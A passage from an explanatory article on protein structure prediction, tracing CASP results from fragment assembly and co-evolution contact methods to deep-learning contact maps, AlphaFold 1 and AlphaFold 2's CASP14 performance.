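3. It rearranges the pieces in a simulation similar to Rosetta's, and builds the unaligned stretches from scratch. Distances on which the templates agree guide the search.
4. It groups the resulting shapes and takes the centre of the largest group.
5. It searches the PDB for structures that resemble this centre, and uses what it finds to guide a second simulation.
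6. It adds the remaining atoms and refines the model.

In CASP7 the Zhang group's entries did notably well on free-modelling targets without exceptionally large computing resources, though Baker's group was the best overall. *Segment assembly, structure alignment and iterative simulation in protein structure prediction* gives an example from CASP10 of how searching by shape can help. For a protein of 169 residues, the Zhang group's free-modelling program, QUARK, produced models with a TM-score of at most 0.32, well below the 0.5 that usually indicates a shared fold. But the models resembled the target enough for a search by shape to find a template with a TM-score of 0.5, which I-TASSER improved to 0.622.

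Such cases were exceptions among hard targets. *Analysis of TASSER-based CASP7 protein structure prediction results* (2007) reports average TM-scores for the final models from TASSER, the program from which I-TASSER developed. The average was 0.904 on the targets with the closest templates, 0.671 on other template-based targets, and only 0.307 on free-modelling targets.

### Why free modelling stalled at about 120 residues

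Free modelling still produced good individual results. The Center cites a CASP7 model with a GDT_TS of 75 as one example, but says progress after CASP4 was mainly for proteins of 120 residues or fewer.

One reason is the number of possible shapes. Suppose a program has 25 candidate pieces for each stretch of nine residues. A protein of 63 residues has seven such stretches, so there are 25⁷, or about 6 billion, combinations. Doubling the length to 126 residues squares that number, to about 4 × 10¹⁹. The score guides the search, so it doesn't have to visit every combination, but it has more ways to get stuck in a larger protein. Once the chain is compact, replacing a piece in the middle usually drives one half into the other, so the program rejects the change.

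Long proteins are harder to predict, and so are proteins that contain sheets. A helix forms contacts between residues a few places apart, so a fragment can contain most of the information the program needs. The strands of a sheet may come from distant parts of the chain, and the program has to bring them together without disturbing the rest of the structure. The six hard CASP4 targets that failed the 40-residue test all consisted mainly of antiparallel sheets, in which neighbouring strands run in opposite directions. By CASP6, assessors saw impressive models of small proteins with a good deal of sheet structure, but models of large targets were still very poor. Modellers also couldn't reliably tell from the sequence where one domain of a large protein ended and the next began.

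Accuracy also leveled off because a program could generate a good model and fail to choose it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the lack of a reliable score for telling better models from worse ones an obstacle to progress. They expected a solution to require representing every atom, because the simplified models of the time left out the detailed packing that determines which shape has the lowest energy.

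More computing gives only limited help with this problem. A longer search is more likely to include the correct shape, but it also produces wrong candidates with better scores. Suppose each candidate's score is its true energy plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest error in a wrong candidate's favour will be about 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 wrong candidates, and about 4.9 among a million. The correct shape gets the best score only if its true energy advantage is larger than these errors.

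The team running Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins by hand, had the same difficulty in CASP10's category for improving existing models. On some targets the players made better models than any group submitted, but the team failed to pick them out and told the players, "Unfortunately, we are very bad at selecting those solutions."

Knowing reliably which residues touch would have eased both problems, because it would have ruled out most shapes before the search began and helped identify the right one afterwards. Researchers were already trying to infer these contacts from co-evolution, but this did not yet raise the scores.

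### What the assessors thought, and what the scores left out

People who looked at the models often saw more progress than the measurements showed. In a review of CASP4, Murzin (2001) reported that two of the three principal assessors thought there had been progress since earlier rounds. The third, who assessed comparative modelling, was less certain because the models were no better than those of CASP3, and Murzin thought the same was probably true of the other two categories. Venclovas and colleagues called the overall results "rather disappointing". They wrote that almost everyone who had inspected the results was convinced of progress, but that they couldn't demonstrate it "in a statistically respectable manner".

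GDT_TS is a poor measure of rough models, so the observers may have seen real improvement that it missed, but similar impressions had proved unreliable before CASP1. Venclovas and colleagues pointed out that a very large improvement would have stood out despite the noise, and none did.

The organisers could point to improvements that were not reflected in the headline scores. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) described automatic servers catching up with human experts as one of the highlights of CASP7. The best server in template-based modelling outperformed all but two of the human groups. This helped biologists, who could use a server but could not hire a CASP team. It was less relevant to the limits of the methods, because servers can catch up without the best models improving. The servers' gains were also uneven. Between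 CASP5 and CASP6, their share of the six best models roughly doubled for easy targets, to about 20 per cent, but fell slightly for harder ones.

Predictors also became better at estimating their own errors. In CASP8 they ranked their submissions more accurately than before, and methods for judging other groups' models improved too. A biologist who knows which parts of a model to trust can do more with it, even if its GDT_TS is unchanged. Moult and colleagues also reported an increase in models that aligned more residues correctly than a copy of the best template could have, and some encouraging first results from refinement. They considered most of these gains notable but minor.

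The CASP10 comparison is the strongest evidence that the flat scores understate progress. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a substantial improvement since CASP5 in the regions that a single template could not supply, which is where modelling adds most to what is already in the PDB. They called the flat backbone scores puzzling and gave two explanations. The first was that targets had become harder because laboratories were solving larger and more unusual structures. The second was that the growth of the PDB had in some ways made it harder to choose the best template. The first explanation is plausible, because the difficulty scale does not account for size or unusual structure. The second describes a weakness of the methods, since predictors could not reliably pick out the better templates that were available.

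## How did evolutionary data and deep learning restart progress?

Progress resumed when researchers learned to infer which of a protein's residues touch by comparing the sequences of related proteins. Between 2009 and 2012, several groups published statistical methods that separated real contacts from misleading correlations. Deep neural networks then made the predicted contacts more accurate. In CASP's contact test, the best group's precision rose from 27 per cent in 2014 to 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, first entered CASP in the 2018 round, CASP13, and its system AlphaFold 1 had the most accurate results overall.

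### Residues that change together

When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit between them, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. Over a long evolutionary history, this co-evolution makes the two corresponding columns of the protein family's sequence alignment vary together.

Suppose half the sequences in a protein family have lysine, which is positively charged, at position 20 and glutamate, which is negatively charged, at position 85. The other half have glutamate at 20 and lysine at 85. No sequence has two lysines or two glutamates at these positions, which would repel each other, so the two positions probably touch.

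Mutual information measures how far two columns depart from independence, and it is zero for unrelated columns. If positions 20 and 85 varied independently, each of the four possible pairings would occur in a quarter of the sequences. Instead, two pairings each occur in half the sequences, so the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

*Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1968 paper on ribonuclease, the enzyme that Anfinsen unfolded and refolded. By 1994 researchers were using it to predict contacts, and CASP has tested such predictions since its second round. For many years only about 20 per cent of the best group's most confident predictions were right, because sequence databases were small and the statistical methods had a flaw.

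### Direct and indirect links

Correlation between residues is a flawed sign of contact because it spreads along chains of contacts. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together, even if they are far apart.

Suppose each position can hold one of two amino acids, labelled 1 and 2, and that A and B have the same label in 90 per cent of sequences, as do B and C. A and C match when both pairs match or neither does, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of sequences. If residues D and E touch but match in only 75 per cent of sequences, a ranking by correlation puts the false pair A–C above the true contact D–E. Refined versions of mutual information could not remove this effect because, as *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction methods* points out, they treat each pair as independent of all the others.

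The solution was to fit a single model to the whole alignment. In the Potts model, which comes from physics, the probability of a sequence s₁, s₂, …, s_L is

P(s) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) )

Here hᵢ(sᵢ) measures how strongly position i favours amino acid sᵢ, regardless of the rest of the chain. The coupling Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) measures how strongly positions i and j favour that pair of amino acids, beyond what hᵢ and hⱼ already account for. The constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1. Researchers choose h and J so that the model reproduces how often each amino acid, and each pair of amino acids, occurs at each position or pair of positions in the alignment.

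In the example, suppose J is ln 9 (about 2.2) for A and B when they match, the same for B and C when they match, and zero otherwise. The model then gives match rates of 90 per cent for A and B, 90 per cent for B and C, and 82 per cent for A and C, even though A and C have no coupling. The couplings therefore identify the two real contacts instead of the three suggested by the correlations.

Direct coupling analysis (DCA) ranks pairs of positions by their couplings. Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible sequence, about 10¹⁹⁵ for a protein of 150 residues, so researchers need approximations. Weigt and colleagues (2009) used message passing, which repeatedly updates the estimates for each position from those for the others until they settle. According to *Conditional random field approach to prediction of protein-protein interactions using domain information*, they used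 it to find direct contacts between two kinds of bacterial signalling protein, sensor kinases and response regulators.

Morcos and colleagues (2011) applied DCA to many protein families, using a more efficient approximation called mean field. *Characterization of C-ring component assembly in flagellar motors from amino acid coevolution* gives the score this version uses, called direct information. It is calculated like mutual information, but with the pair frequencies that the pair's own coupling would produce instead of the observed ones. For A and C the score is zero. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, used co-evolution to predict a three-dimensional structure from an alignment.

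PSICOV, which David Jones and colleagues published in 2012, starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of positions varies together. The inverse of this matrix shows which pairs remain linked after accounting for all the other positions. In the example, the correlations are 0.8 for A–B, 0.8 for B–C and 0.64 for A–C (twice the match rate, minus 1). Since 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8, the chain through B accounts for all of the A–C correlation, so the A–C entry in the inverse matrix is zero.

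The covariance matrix for a real protein has a row for every amino acid at every position, so a protein of 150 residues needs 3,000 rows. Few alignments contain enough sequences to invert a matrix of that size reliably. PSICOV therefore estimates the inverse with a penalty that pushes weak entries to exactly zero. This suits proteins because fewer than 2 per cent of residue pairs are in contact.

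Other programs, such as GREMLIN and CCMpred, fit the Potts model by pseudo-likelihood. They choose the values that best predict each residue of a sequence from the rest of that sequence, a calculation that doesn't involve Z.

All these methods need a lot of sequences. A protein of 150 residues has 11,175 pairs of positions, and each pair has 400 couplings, one for every combination of amino acids, which makes about 4.5 million numbers to estimate. In their overview of CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the minimum for accurate predictions at several hundred suitable sequences. Near-copies add little information, so analysts usually report an effective number of sequences, which gives near-copies less weight.

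### Counting correct contacts

CASP counts two residues as a contact if their beta carbons, the first carbon atoms of their side chains, are less than 8 ångströms apart. Glycine has no beta carbon, so CASP uses its alpha carbon instead. The main score covers only long-range contacts, between residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence, because these show how distant parts of the chain come together. Predictors give each pair a probability of being in contact. The assessors take the L/5 most probable long-range pairs, where L is the protein's length, and calculate the precision, the percentage of those pairs that are in contact.

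A protein of 150 residues has 8,001 pairs at least 24 positions apart. The assessors check the top 30. If 21 of those are in contact, the precision is 70 per cent. The table gives the best group's average precision on free-modelling targets and what that precision would mean for a protein of this length.

| Round | Best group's precision | Correct pairs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| CASP10 (2012) | about 21% | 6 |
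| CASP11 (2014) | 26.7% | 8 |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47.1% | 14 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | 21 |

L/5 precision somewhat overstates predictors' success, because it checks only their most confident choices. If the protein has 300 long-range contacts, a perfect list of 30 contains a tenth of them. Shrestha and colleagues also calculated an F-score, which combines precision with the share of all true contacts found, on lists of L pairs instead of L/5. Even the best predictions for each CASP13 target, chosen from all groups, averaged only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then L/5 precision was also becoming less able to distinguish between groups, since the best predictions were perfect on 10 of the 31 targets.

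The statistical methods had been published before CASP10 but brought no obvious gain in that round. The first sign of a gain came in CASP11, where Jones's program MetaPSICOV performed best. It feeds the results of three co-evolution programs, including PSICOV and CCMpred, into a small neural network, along with other information such as which parts of the chain are likely to form helices or sheets.

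These predicted contacts were still too inaccurate to be much use for building structures. The CASP11 organisers gave modellers predicted contacts for some targets and, in a separate exercise, correct ones. Kinch, Li and colleagues found in *Assessment of CASP11 contact-assisted predictions* that the predicted contacts led to relatively poor results, whereas correct contacts significantly improved the models of most targets.

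In CASP12, 26 groups did better than the best group of CASP11. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the key advance was the proper treatment of indirect links. In *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (2018), Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues also credit machine learning and the growth of sequence databases. The rankings support this broader explanation, because GREMLIN, which handles indirect links by pseudo-likelihood alone, without a neural network, came 26th out of 32 methods.

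Schaarschmidt and colleagues also tested whether the CASP12 contacts improved structures. They ran Rosetta, the fragment-assembly program, on 14 free-modelling targets, with and without a penalty for breaking the predicted contacts. Without contacts, the best model across all targets had a GDT_TS of 63, but the best model that Rosetta ranked in the top five for its target had only 45. With contacts, the best model had a GDT_TS of 70, and Rosetta ranked it in the top five. Contacts therefore helped with both generating good models and selecting them, and selection had held back free modelling since the 1990s.

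The team made about 2.6 million models with contacts and only 14,000 without, so the comparison favours contacts. The benefit was also uneven. For one target, even some entirely correct lists of contacts did not improve the model.

### Treating the contact map as an image

A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column for each residue. A cell is 1 if the two residues touch and 0 if they don't. Real maps have recognisable patterns. Two neighbouring strands of a sheet appear as a line of contacts, parallel to the grid's main diagonal if the strands point the same way and at right angles to it if they point in opposite directions. Packed helices produce contacts at regular intervals. An isolated contact in a predicted map is therefore suspicious, and a gap in the middle of a line is probably an error.

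DCA does not use these patterns. Some programs had begun to use them, including PconsC2 (*Improved Contact Predictions Using the Recognition of Protein Like Contact Patterns*), but their networks had few layers. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago adopted a much deeper type of network from image recognition. In *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) compare the task to labelling every pixel in a picture.

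The first part of their network processes features of the sequence, such as how variable each position is. The second part works on a grid with one cell for each pair of residues, starting from co-evolution scores and the first part's output. Each layer is a convolution, which calculates a new value for each cell from the cells around it. A 3 × 3 convolution uses only the immediate neighbours, but after 60 such layers a cell's value can depend on cells 60 places away. Very deep networks had been hard to train, but residual networks make it easier by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, so that the block only has to learn a correction. The last step turns each cell's values into a probability that the two residues are in contact.

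Wang and colleagues trained the network on known structures and compared it with earlier programs on four sets of proteins. These are the precisions for the top L/5 long-range pairs:

| Test set | PSICOV | CCMpred | MetaPSICOV | Xu's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 families, many with large alignments | 70% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| 105 CASP11 proteins | 33% | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| 398 membrane proteins | 34% | 45% | 55% | 73% |
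| 76 hard targets from CAMEO | 23% | 26% | 42% | 65% |

CAMEO is a continuous blind test for prediction servers. Xu's network had its smallest lead on families with many known relatives, where co-evolution alone did well. Structures built from the network's contacts had the correct fold for 203 of the 579 proteins in the last three sets, counting the best of five models for each protein. Contacts from MetaPSICOV gave correct folds for 79 proteins, and those from CCMpred for 62.

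These tests were mostly retrospective, and MetaPSICOV's results show how much the choice of proteins matters. Its precision was 54 per cent on the 105 CASP11 proteins, but the best precision in the competition itself, measured only on free-modelling targets, was 27 per cent. An incomplete version of Xu's network came first in the blind test of CASP12, but its lead over the other top groups was not statistically significant.

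By CASP13, every leading group in the contact category used deep networks, and the best group from CASP12 would not have made the top third. The targets had not become noticeably easier. Shrestha and colleagues found that the best templates were about as similar to the targets as in CASP12. They also found no significant difference in alignment depth over three rounds, although about 30 targets a round is too few to rule out a modest difference.

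Some CASP13 contact predictions were surprisingly accurate for proteins with almost no known relatives. Co-evolution can't explain this accuracy, because there were hardly any related sequences to align. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the networks recognise familiar fragments and ways of combining them, or may in effect have memorised similar sequences from training. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that it was not clear what the networks had learned about protein architecture.

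### How AlphaFold 1 works

A contact map treats residues 9 ångströms apart the same as residues 40 ångströms apart, since neither pair is in contact. AlphaFold 1 predicts distances instead. DeepMind was not the first to do this, and Xu's group also did it in CASP13, but DeepMind used distances most successfully. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. Jones, who had developed PSICOV and MetaPSICOV, co-authored the paper.

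AlphaFold 1 also starts from a multiple sequence alignment. It fits a Potts model to the alignment and passes the couplings to a residual network with 220 blocks. CCMpred reduces the couplings for each pair of positions to a single score, but AlphaFold 1 also keeps all 484 of them (22 × 22, because it uses symbols beyond those for the twenty amino acids). For every pair of residues, the network predicts a probability for each of 64 distance bins, which are about 0.3 ångströms wide and cover the range from 2 to 22 ångströms. A narrow peak indicates a confident prediction, and these predictions tended to be more accurate.

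The system then turns the probabilities into a potential, a score that is low when a structure agrees with the predictions:

V = −Σᵢ<ⱼ ln [ P(dᵢⱼ) / P_ref(dᵢⱼ) ]

P(dᵢⱼ) is the predicted probability of the distance between residues i and j. P_ref is the probability from a second network that is given the protein's length but not its sequence, so dividing by it removes the preference for distances that are common in all proteins. If the probability of 8 ångströms is 0.40 and the reference value is 0.05, that distance contributes −ln 8, or about −2.1, to the potential. If 15 ångströms has a probability of 0.01 and a reference value of 0.04, it contributes about +1.4. Moving the pair from 15 to 8 ångströms would lower the potential by about 3.5.

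AlphaFold 1 joins the values for the separate bins into a smooth curve. It adds a term for the backbone angles, which a network also predicts, and a term from Rosetta that penalises overlapping atoms.

Because the potential is smooth, the program can minimise it by gradient descent. It describes the chain by two angles per residue, or 300 angles for a protein of 150 residues. It calculates how turning each angle slightly would change the potential, turns all the angles at once in the directions that lower it, and repeats. Rosetta, by contrast, changes one stretch of the chain at a time. AlphaFold 1 settles on a structure after a few hundred steps, and it can fold a whole chain without first dividing it into domains.

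Gradient descent can still stop in a local minimum, a shape that no small change improves, so the program restarts many times. It keeps the 20 structures with the lowest potential and begins most new runs from one of them, with random changes to its angles. In CASP13, DeepMind made 5,000 runs for each chain. Most of these runs probably added little, because average accuracy levelled off after a few restarts in DeepMind's later tests.

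Senior and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The average TM-score on their 377 test proteins was about 0.64 with the full system and 0.27 without the distance term. Removing any other term made little difference. Merging the distance bins did not reduce accuracy until fewer than six remained, so the system needed more than a yes-or-no answer for each pair, but not distances to a fraction of an ångström.

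### What CASP13 measured

CASP13 had 31 free-modelling domains and 12 on the border with template-based modelling. AlphaFold 1 produced models with a TM-score of at least 0.7 for 24 of these 43 domains, and the next best method did so for 14. On the free-modelling domains, AlphaFold 1's summed z-score was 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group, counting the best of the five models each group could submit. Assessors who inspected the models by eye chose AlphaFold 1's as the best nearly twice as often as those of any other group. Although it used no templates, it ranked fourth on template-based targets when groups were judged by their first models, and first when they were judged by the best of five.

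The result doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because DeepMind only began using that method partway through the round, with target T0975. Before then, it had built its models by fragment assembly guided by predicted distances. Senior and colleagues later found gradient descent more accurate in every category of target, but both methods relied on the distance predictions, which probably account for most of the lead.

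In earlier rounds, the best models' GDT_TS fell steeply as targets became harder, but in CASP13 the trend line stayed above 60 even for the hardest targets. DeepMind was not solely responsible, since Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a similar, slightly weaker rise when they averaged the best models from six groups. Easier targets probably don't explain the improvement either, because the estimated difficulty of free-modelling targets had hardly changed over three rounds.

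Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that, for single chains with enough known relatives, the new methods "essentially solve" the prediction of the overall fold. Every free-modelling target with at least one effective sequence per residue had a model with a GDT_TS above 50, which usually means the fold is correct. But Shrestha and colleagues counted 20 of the 31 targets as having fewer sequences than that. Most targets with at least 0.1 effective sequences per residue also had a model above 50, so having few sequences hurt predictions less than it would have in CASP12.

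No single group did as well as the trend line. The best group's average GDT_TS on free-modelling targets rose from 41 in CASP12 to 56 in CASP13, and Shrestha and colleagues judged that about half of these targets still had no correct model. Some of the weaker models were of proteins whose shape depends on the molecules they bind, which 2018 methods could not take into account.

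## How does AlphaFold 2 work, and what did CASP measure in 2020?

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that computes the positions of all a protein's atoms except hydrogen, using the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences. AlphaFold 1 predicted distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2's network produces the structure itself, so DeepMind could train every part of it on the error in the final structure. DeepMind entered it in CASP14, in 2020, where its median GDT_TS was 92.4.

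Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, is a good example to follow through the system. It was target T1064 in CASP14, has 106 residues and had no detectable template.

### From a sequence to two tables

The system first runs standard search programs on several sequence databases. The largest, which the team built for the purpose, holds about 2.2 billion sequences, including many from soil and seawater samples. The searches are set to return too many sequences rather than too few, so some unrelated ones get into the alignment, but the network was trained on alignments with just as many errors of this kind. A second search looks for templates in the PDB.

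For ORF8, the first search found only 19 sequences. Accuracy falls substantially below about 30, and improves little beyond about 100.

The network then works on two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has a row and a column for each residue, so ORF8's has 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers. The network learns in training how to use these numbers, without anyone assigning them a meaning such as "distance".

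### The Evoformer

The first part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks, and every block updates each table from the other.

To update the pair table, a block takes two residues, multiplies their numbers within each sequence, and adds the products over all sequences. This can detect the same joint variation that a Potts model finds. The Evoformer repeats this calculation in every block, using an alignment table that earlier blocks have changed, whereas AlphaFold 1 calculated its couplings once, before its network started.

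Information passes back to the alignment table through attention, a step that gives each cell a weighted average of information from other cells. The network calculates the weights from the cells' contents, and here it also uses the pair table. If the pair table suggests that two residues are related, the network can pass more information between their columns.

The pair table also has to be internally consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. A table that puts them 20 ångströms apart can't describe a real shape, even if each of the three values looks plausible alone. The Evoformer therefore updates the cell for residues i and j using the cells that connect each of them to a third residue, k. It does this for every k, which makes 104 triangles for each pair in ORF8.

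The Evoformer has two such triangle updates. The multiplicative update multiplies the numbers for i–k and j–k and sums the products over all k. Triangle attention takes a weighted average of the i–k cells, and each weight depends partly on the j–k cell that completes the triangle. Both updates bring together values that ought to agree, but they don't force the distances to agree, and the network learns from known structures how to reconcile them. The convolutions in AlphaFold 1 combined neighbouring cells of the grid, whereas the three cells of a triangle may be far apart in the grid.

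### Moving each residue as a rigid body

The second part, the structure module, builds the protein in three dimensions. It treats three backbone atoms of each residue (the nitrogen, the alpha carbon and the next carbon) as one rigid piece with a position and an orientation. ORF8's 106 pieces all start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then moves and rotates them in several steps.

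At each step, the module first uses invariant point attention to pass information between residues. This method places points around each residue, at positions set relative to that residue's own piece. The closer two residues' points are, the more weight the residues get in each other's averages. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the distances between these points, so the network doesn't have to relearn each structure for every orientation. The module then calculates how far to move and turn each piece. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains.

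AlphaFold 2 treats the residues as separate pieces that can move independently, with no chain connecting them. In Rosetta and AlphaFold 1, changing a backbone angle moved everything beyond it, which made the middle of a compact shape hard to improve. AlphaFold 2 can improve every part of the structure at once, but it often breaks the bonds between residues in the process. A penalty in the last stage of training discourages these breaks. After the prediction, a conventional energy calculation repairs any that remain, which makes the structure chemically realistic but no more accurate.

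### Measuring error from each residue

To train the network, DeepMind needed a measure of how wrong a structure is. It used the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). A frame is a set of axes attached to one residue. The calculation superposes the predicted and measured structures so that one residue's frame matches exactly, measures how far every atom is from its correct position, and repeats this for every other residue:

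FAPE = average over all frames k and atoms i of min(dᵢₖ, c)

Here dᵢₖ is the error in atom i when frame k is matched, and c is a cap that stops a few very large errors from dominating.

Suppose a protein has two domains of equal size, each predicted perfectly but set at the wrong angle to the other. Half of the frame-atom pairs lie within a single domain and have zero error, while the other half have errors of at most c. The network therefore gets no penalty for the structure within each domain and a limited penalty for the angle between them.

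FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. The distances between atoms are the same in both, so a measure based only on distances gives them the same score. But an atom to the left of a residue's axes would be to the right in the mirror image, and FAPE counts that as an error.

### Recycling and confidence

The system feeds the network's output back in as input and runs it again, which the paper calls recycling. To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transporter with thousands of known relatives, the two domains were right within the first few blocks. The structure of ORF8 changed several times and needed nearly all 192 steps.

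The network also estimates its own accuracy by predicting each residue's lDDT score. The predicted score is called pLDDT. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76, with little overall bias. The paper's fitted line gives an average true score of about 79 for chains with a pLDDT of 80.

DeepMind relied on this estimate for ORF8, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. The first prediction had low confidence, so the team tried other databases and kept the alignment that gave the highest pLDDT, which had five more sequences. It also built an experimental version of the network that could produce several different structures, ran it repeatedly and ranked most of its submissions by pLDDT. Searching for high pLDDT can produce structures that score well on it but are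 inaccurate, so the team first checked the ranking on five other viral proteins with few known relatives. The best ORF8 model scored 87 against the crystal structure.

### Training and self-distillation

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released by 30 April 2018, two years before CASP14 began. Training used about 10 million samples, each a stretch of up to 256 residues. The first stage took about a week on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors, and tuning on longer stretches took another four days. During training, the team also hid or altered random residues in the alignments and had the network predict the originals, which teaches it how residues vary together without anyone choosing a formula for that relationship.

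The PDB is small compared with the sequence databases, so the team used self-distillation to learn from proteins with no measured structure. A first version of the network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences. The team kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 per cent of the examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from the PDB.

The second network was trained to reproduce the first network's predictions from less information. The first had each protein's full alignment, but the second got only some of the sequences and a random stretch of the chain, which made it better at using sparse data. Jumper and colleagues report that this self-distillation considerably improved accuracy, though the network also reached high accuracy when trained on PDB structures alone.

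### Which parts mattered

The team tested what each part of the network contributed by training versions without that part (ablations). It compared these with the average of three complete networks on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 recent PDB chains with little template coverage. The team concluded that many mechanisms contribute to the gain in accuracy and that no single component accounts for it. For example, a network with only one of the two triangle updates still produces accurate structures, but using both is more accurate. In AlphaFold 1, by contrast, removing the distance predictions cut the average TM-score by more than half.

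Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had written widely read essays on the previous round, drew a similar lesson in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. He listed more than a dozen design options, such as new loss functions, templates and different kinds of attention, and wrote that DeepMind appeared to have used all of them.

Ablations can understate a component's contribution if another can replace it. In the team's tests, removing the largest database lowered the average GDT_TS on CASP14 proteins by 0.4 points, and removing another large database, MGnify, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few changed by more than 20 points.

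### The scores in CASP14

The table compares AlphaFold 2 with the next best group. The first two rows leave out the worst-placed 5 per cent of residues.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone RMSD | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median all-atom RMSD | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 90.8 |

AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error was less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The uncertainty ranges for the two backbone figures, 0.85 to 1.16 and 2.7 to 4.0 ångströms, do not overlap.

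Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that for about two-thirds of the 96 evaluation units, the best model scored above 90, the level they consider competitive with experiment. AlphaFold 2 produced nearly all of these models, and another group scored higher on only four targets. The trend line for the best models falls only from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. Other groups also improved on their 2018 results but did not consistently approach experimental accuracy.

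For free-modelling targets, about 30 per cent of the best models scored above 90 and 75 per cent scored at least 80, so the median was between 80 and 90. In CASP13, the best group averaged 56 on such targets. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) ranked AlphaFold 2 first on all but two of the difficult targets.

AlphaFold 2's lead varied greatly from target to target. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) lists the best and second-best scores for some targets. The scores were 98 and 96 for one protein from a bacterial toxin complex, and 96 and 61 for a protein domain that binds a modified form of DNA.

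The size of the improvement surprised specialists. After CASP13, AlQuraishi had expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid", he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the category that allows human help, but nearly all the predictions were automatic. According to Jumper and colleagues, manual adjustments for three targets raised the average score by 1.14 points over that of the system as it stood when those targets were released.

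One of the three was an RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues. The network had been trained on much shorter stretches, and parts of its prediction for the whole chain collapsed or failed to fold. The team predicted the domains separately and fed the results back in as artificial templates. They then tuned the network on stretches of 384 residues, which fixed the problem. By the end of the round, the submitted entry's first-choice models scored only 0.01 points better than the automatic system's.

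AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside CASP. On 3,144 newly released chains without close relatives in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, again excluding the worst 5 per cent of residues. This is higher than the CASP figure partly because it covers whole chains and so includes errors in how domains fit together.

### Choosing the best model

In earlier rounds, modellers had often produced a good structure but failed to recognise it. AlphaFold 2's error estimates were accurate enough to help identify good structures. Its estimates of how far each residue was out of place scored 0.91 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

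DeepMind submitted five models per target, ranked by pLDDT, and the first scored 0.69 points more on average than the mean of all five. Jumper and colleagues call this 86 per cent of the possible gain, but their own averages imply about 46 per cent. The five models averaged 87.32, the first choices 88.01 and the best of each five 88.81, so ranking achieved 0.69 of a possible 1.49 points. By either figure, ranking made little difference, because the five models were usually about equally good.

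Programs that other groups had designed to rate models did badly on AlphaFold's predictions. In 2020 CASP participants modelled ten proteins from the Covid-19 virus whose structures were unknown. When laboratories later solved two of them, the AlphaFold models were by far the most accurate. Only one of the rating programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that the programs relying on agreement among models failed because AlphaFold's were so different from the rest.

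AlphaFold can also estimate the accuracy of other programs' models. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports a test on the 150 best server models for each CASP14 target. AlphaFold's confidence scores identified good models better than any method entered in CASP14's accuracy-estimation category, even when AlphaFold was given no multiple sequence alignment.

### Was the model wrong, or the experiment?

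In earlier rounds, assessors could safely attribute most differences between predicted and measured structures to errors in the prediction. In CASP14, many of the differences were so small that errors in the measured structure might explain them. Average scores were lower for crystal structures with poorer resolution, which show less fine detail, and lower still for cryo-EM structures. But this is weak evidence that experimental error lowered the scores, because harder targets also tended to have poorer data.

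Daniel Rigden examined disputed residues in seven targets with scores from 72 to 93, and found that most lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the models of these regions are probably closer to the protein's shape in a living cell than the crystal structures are.

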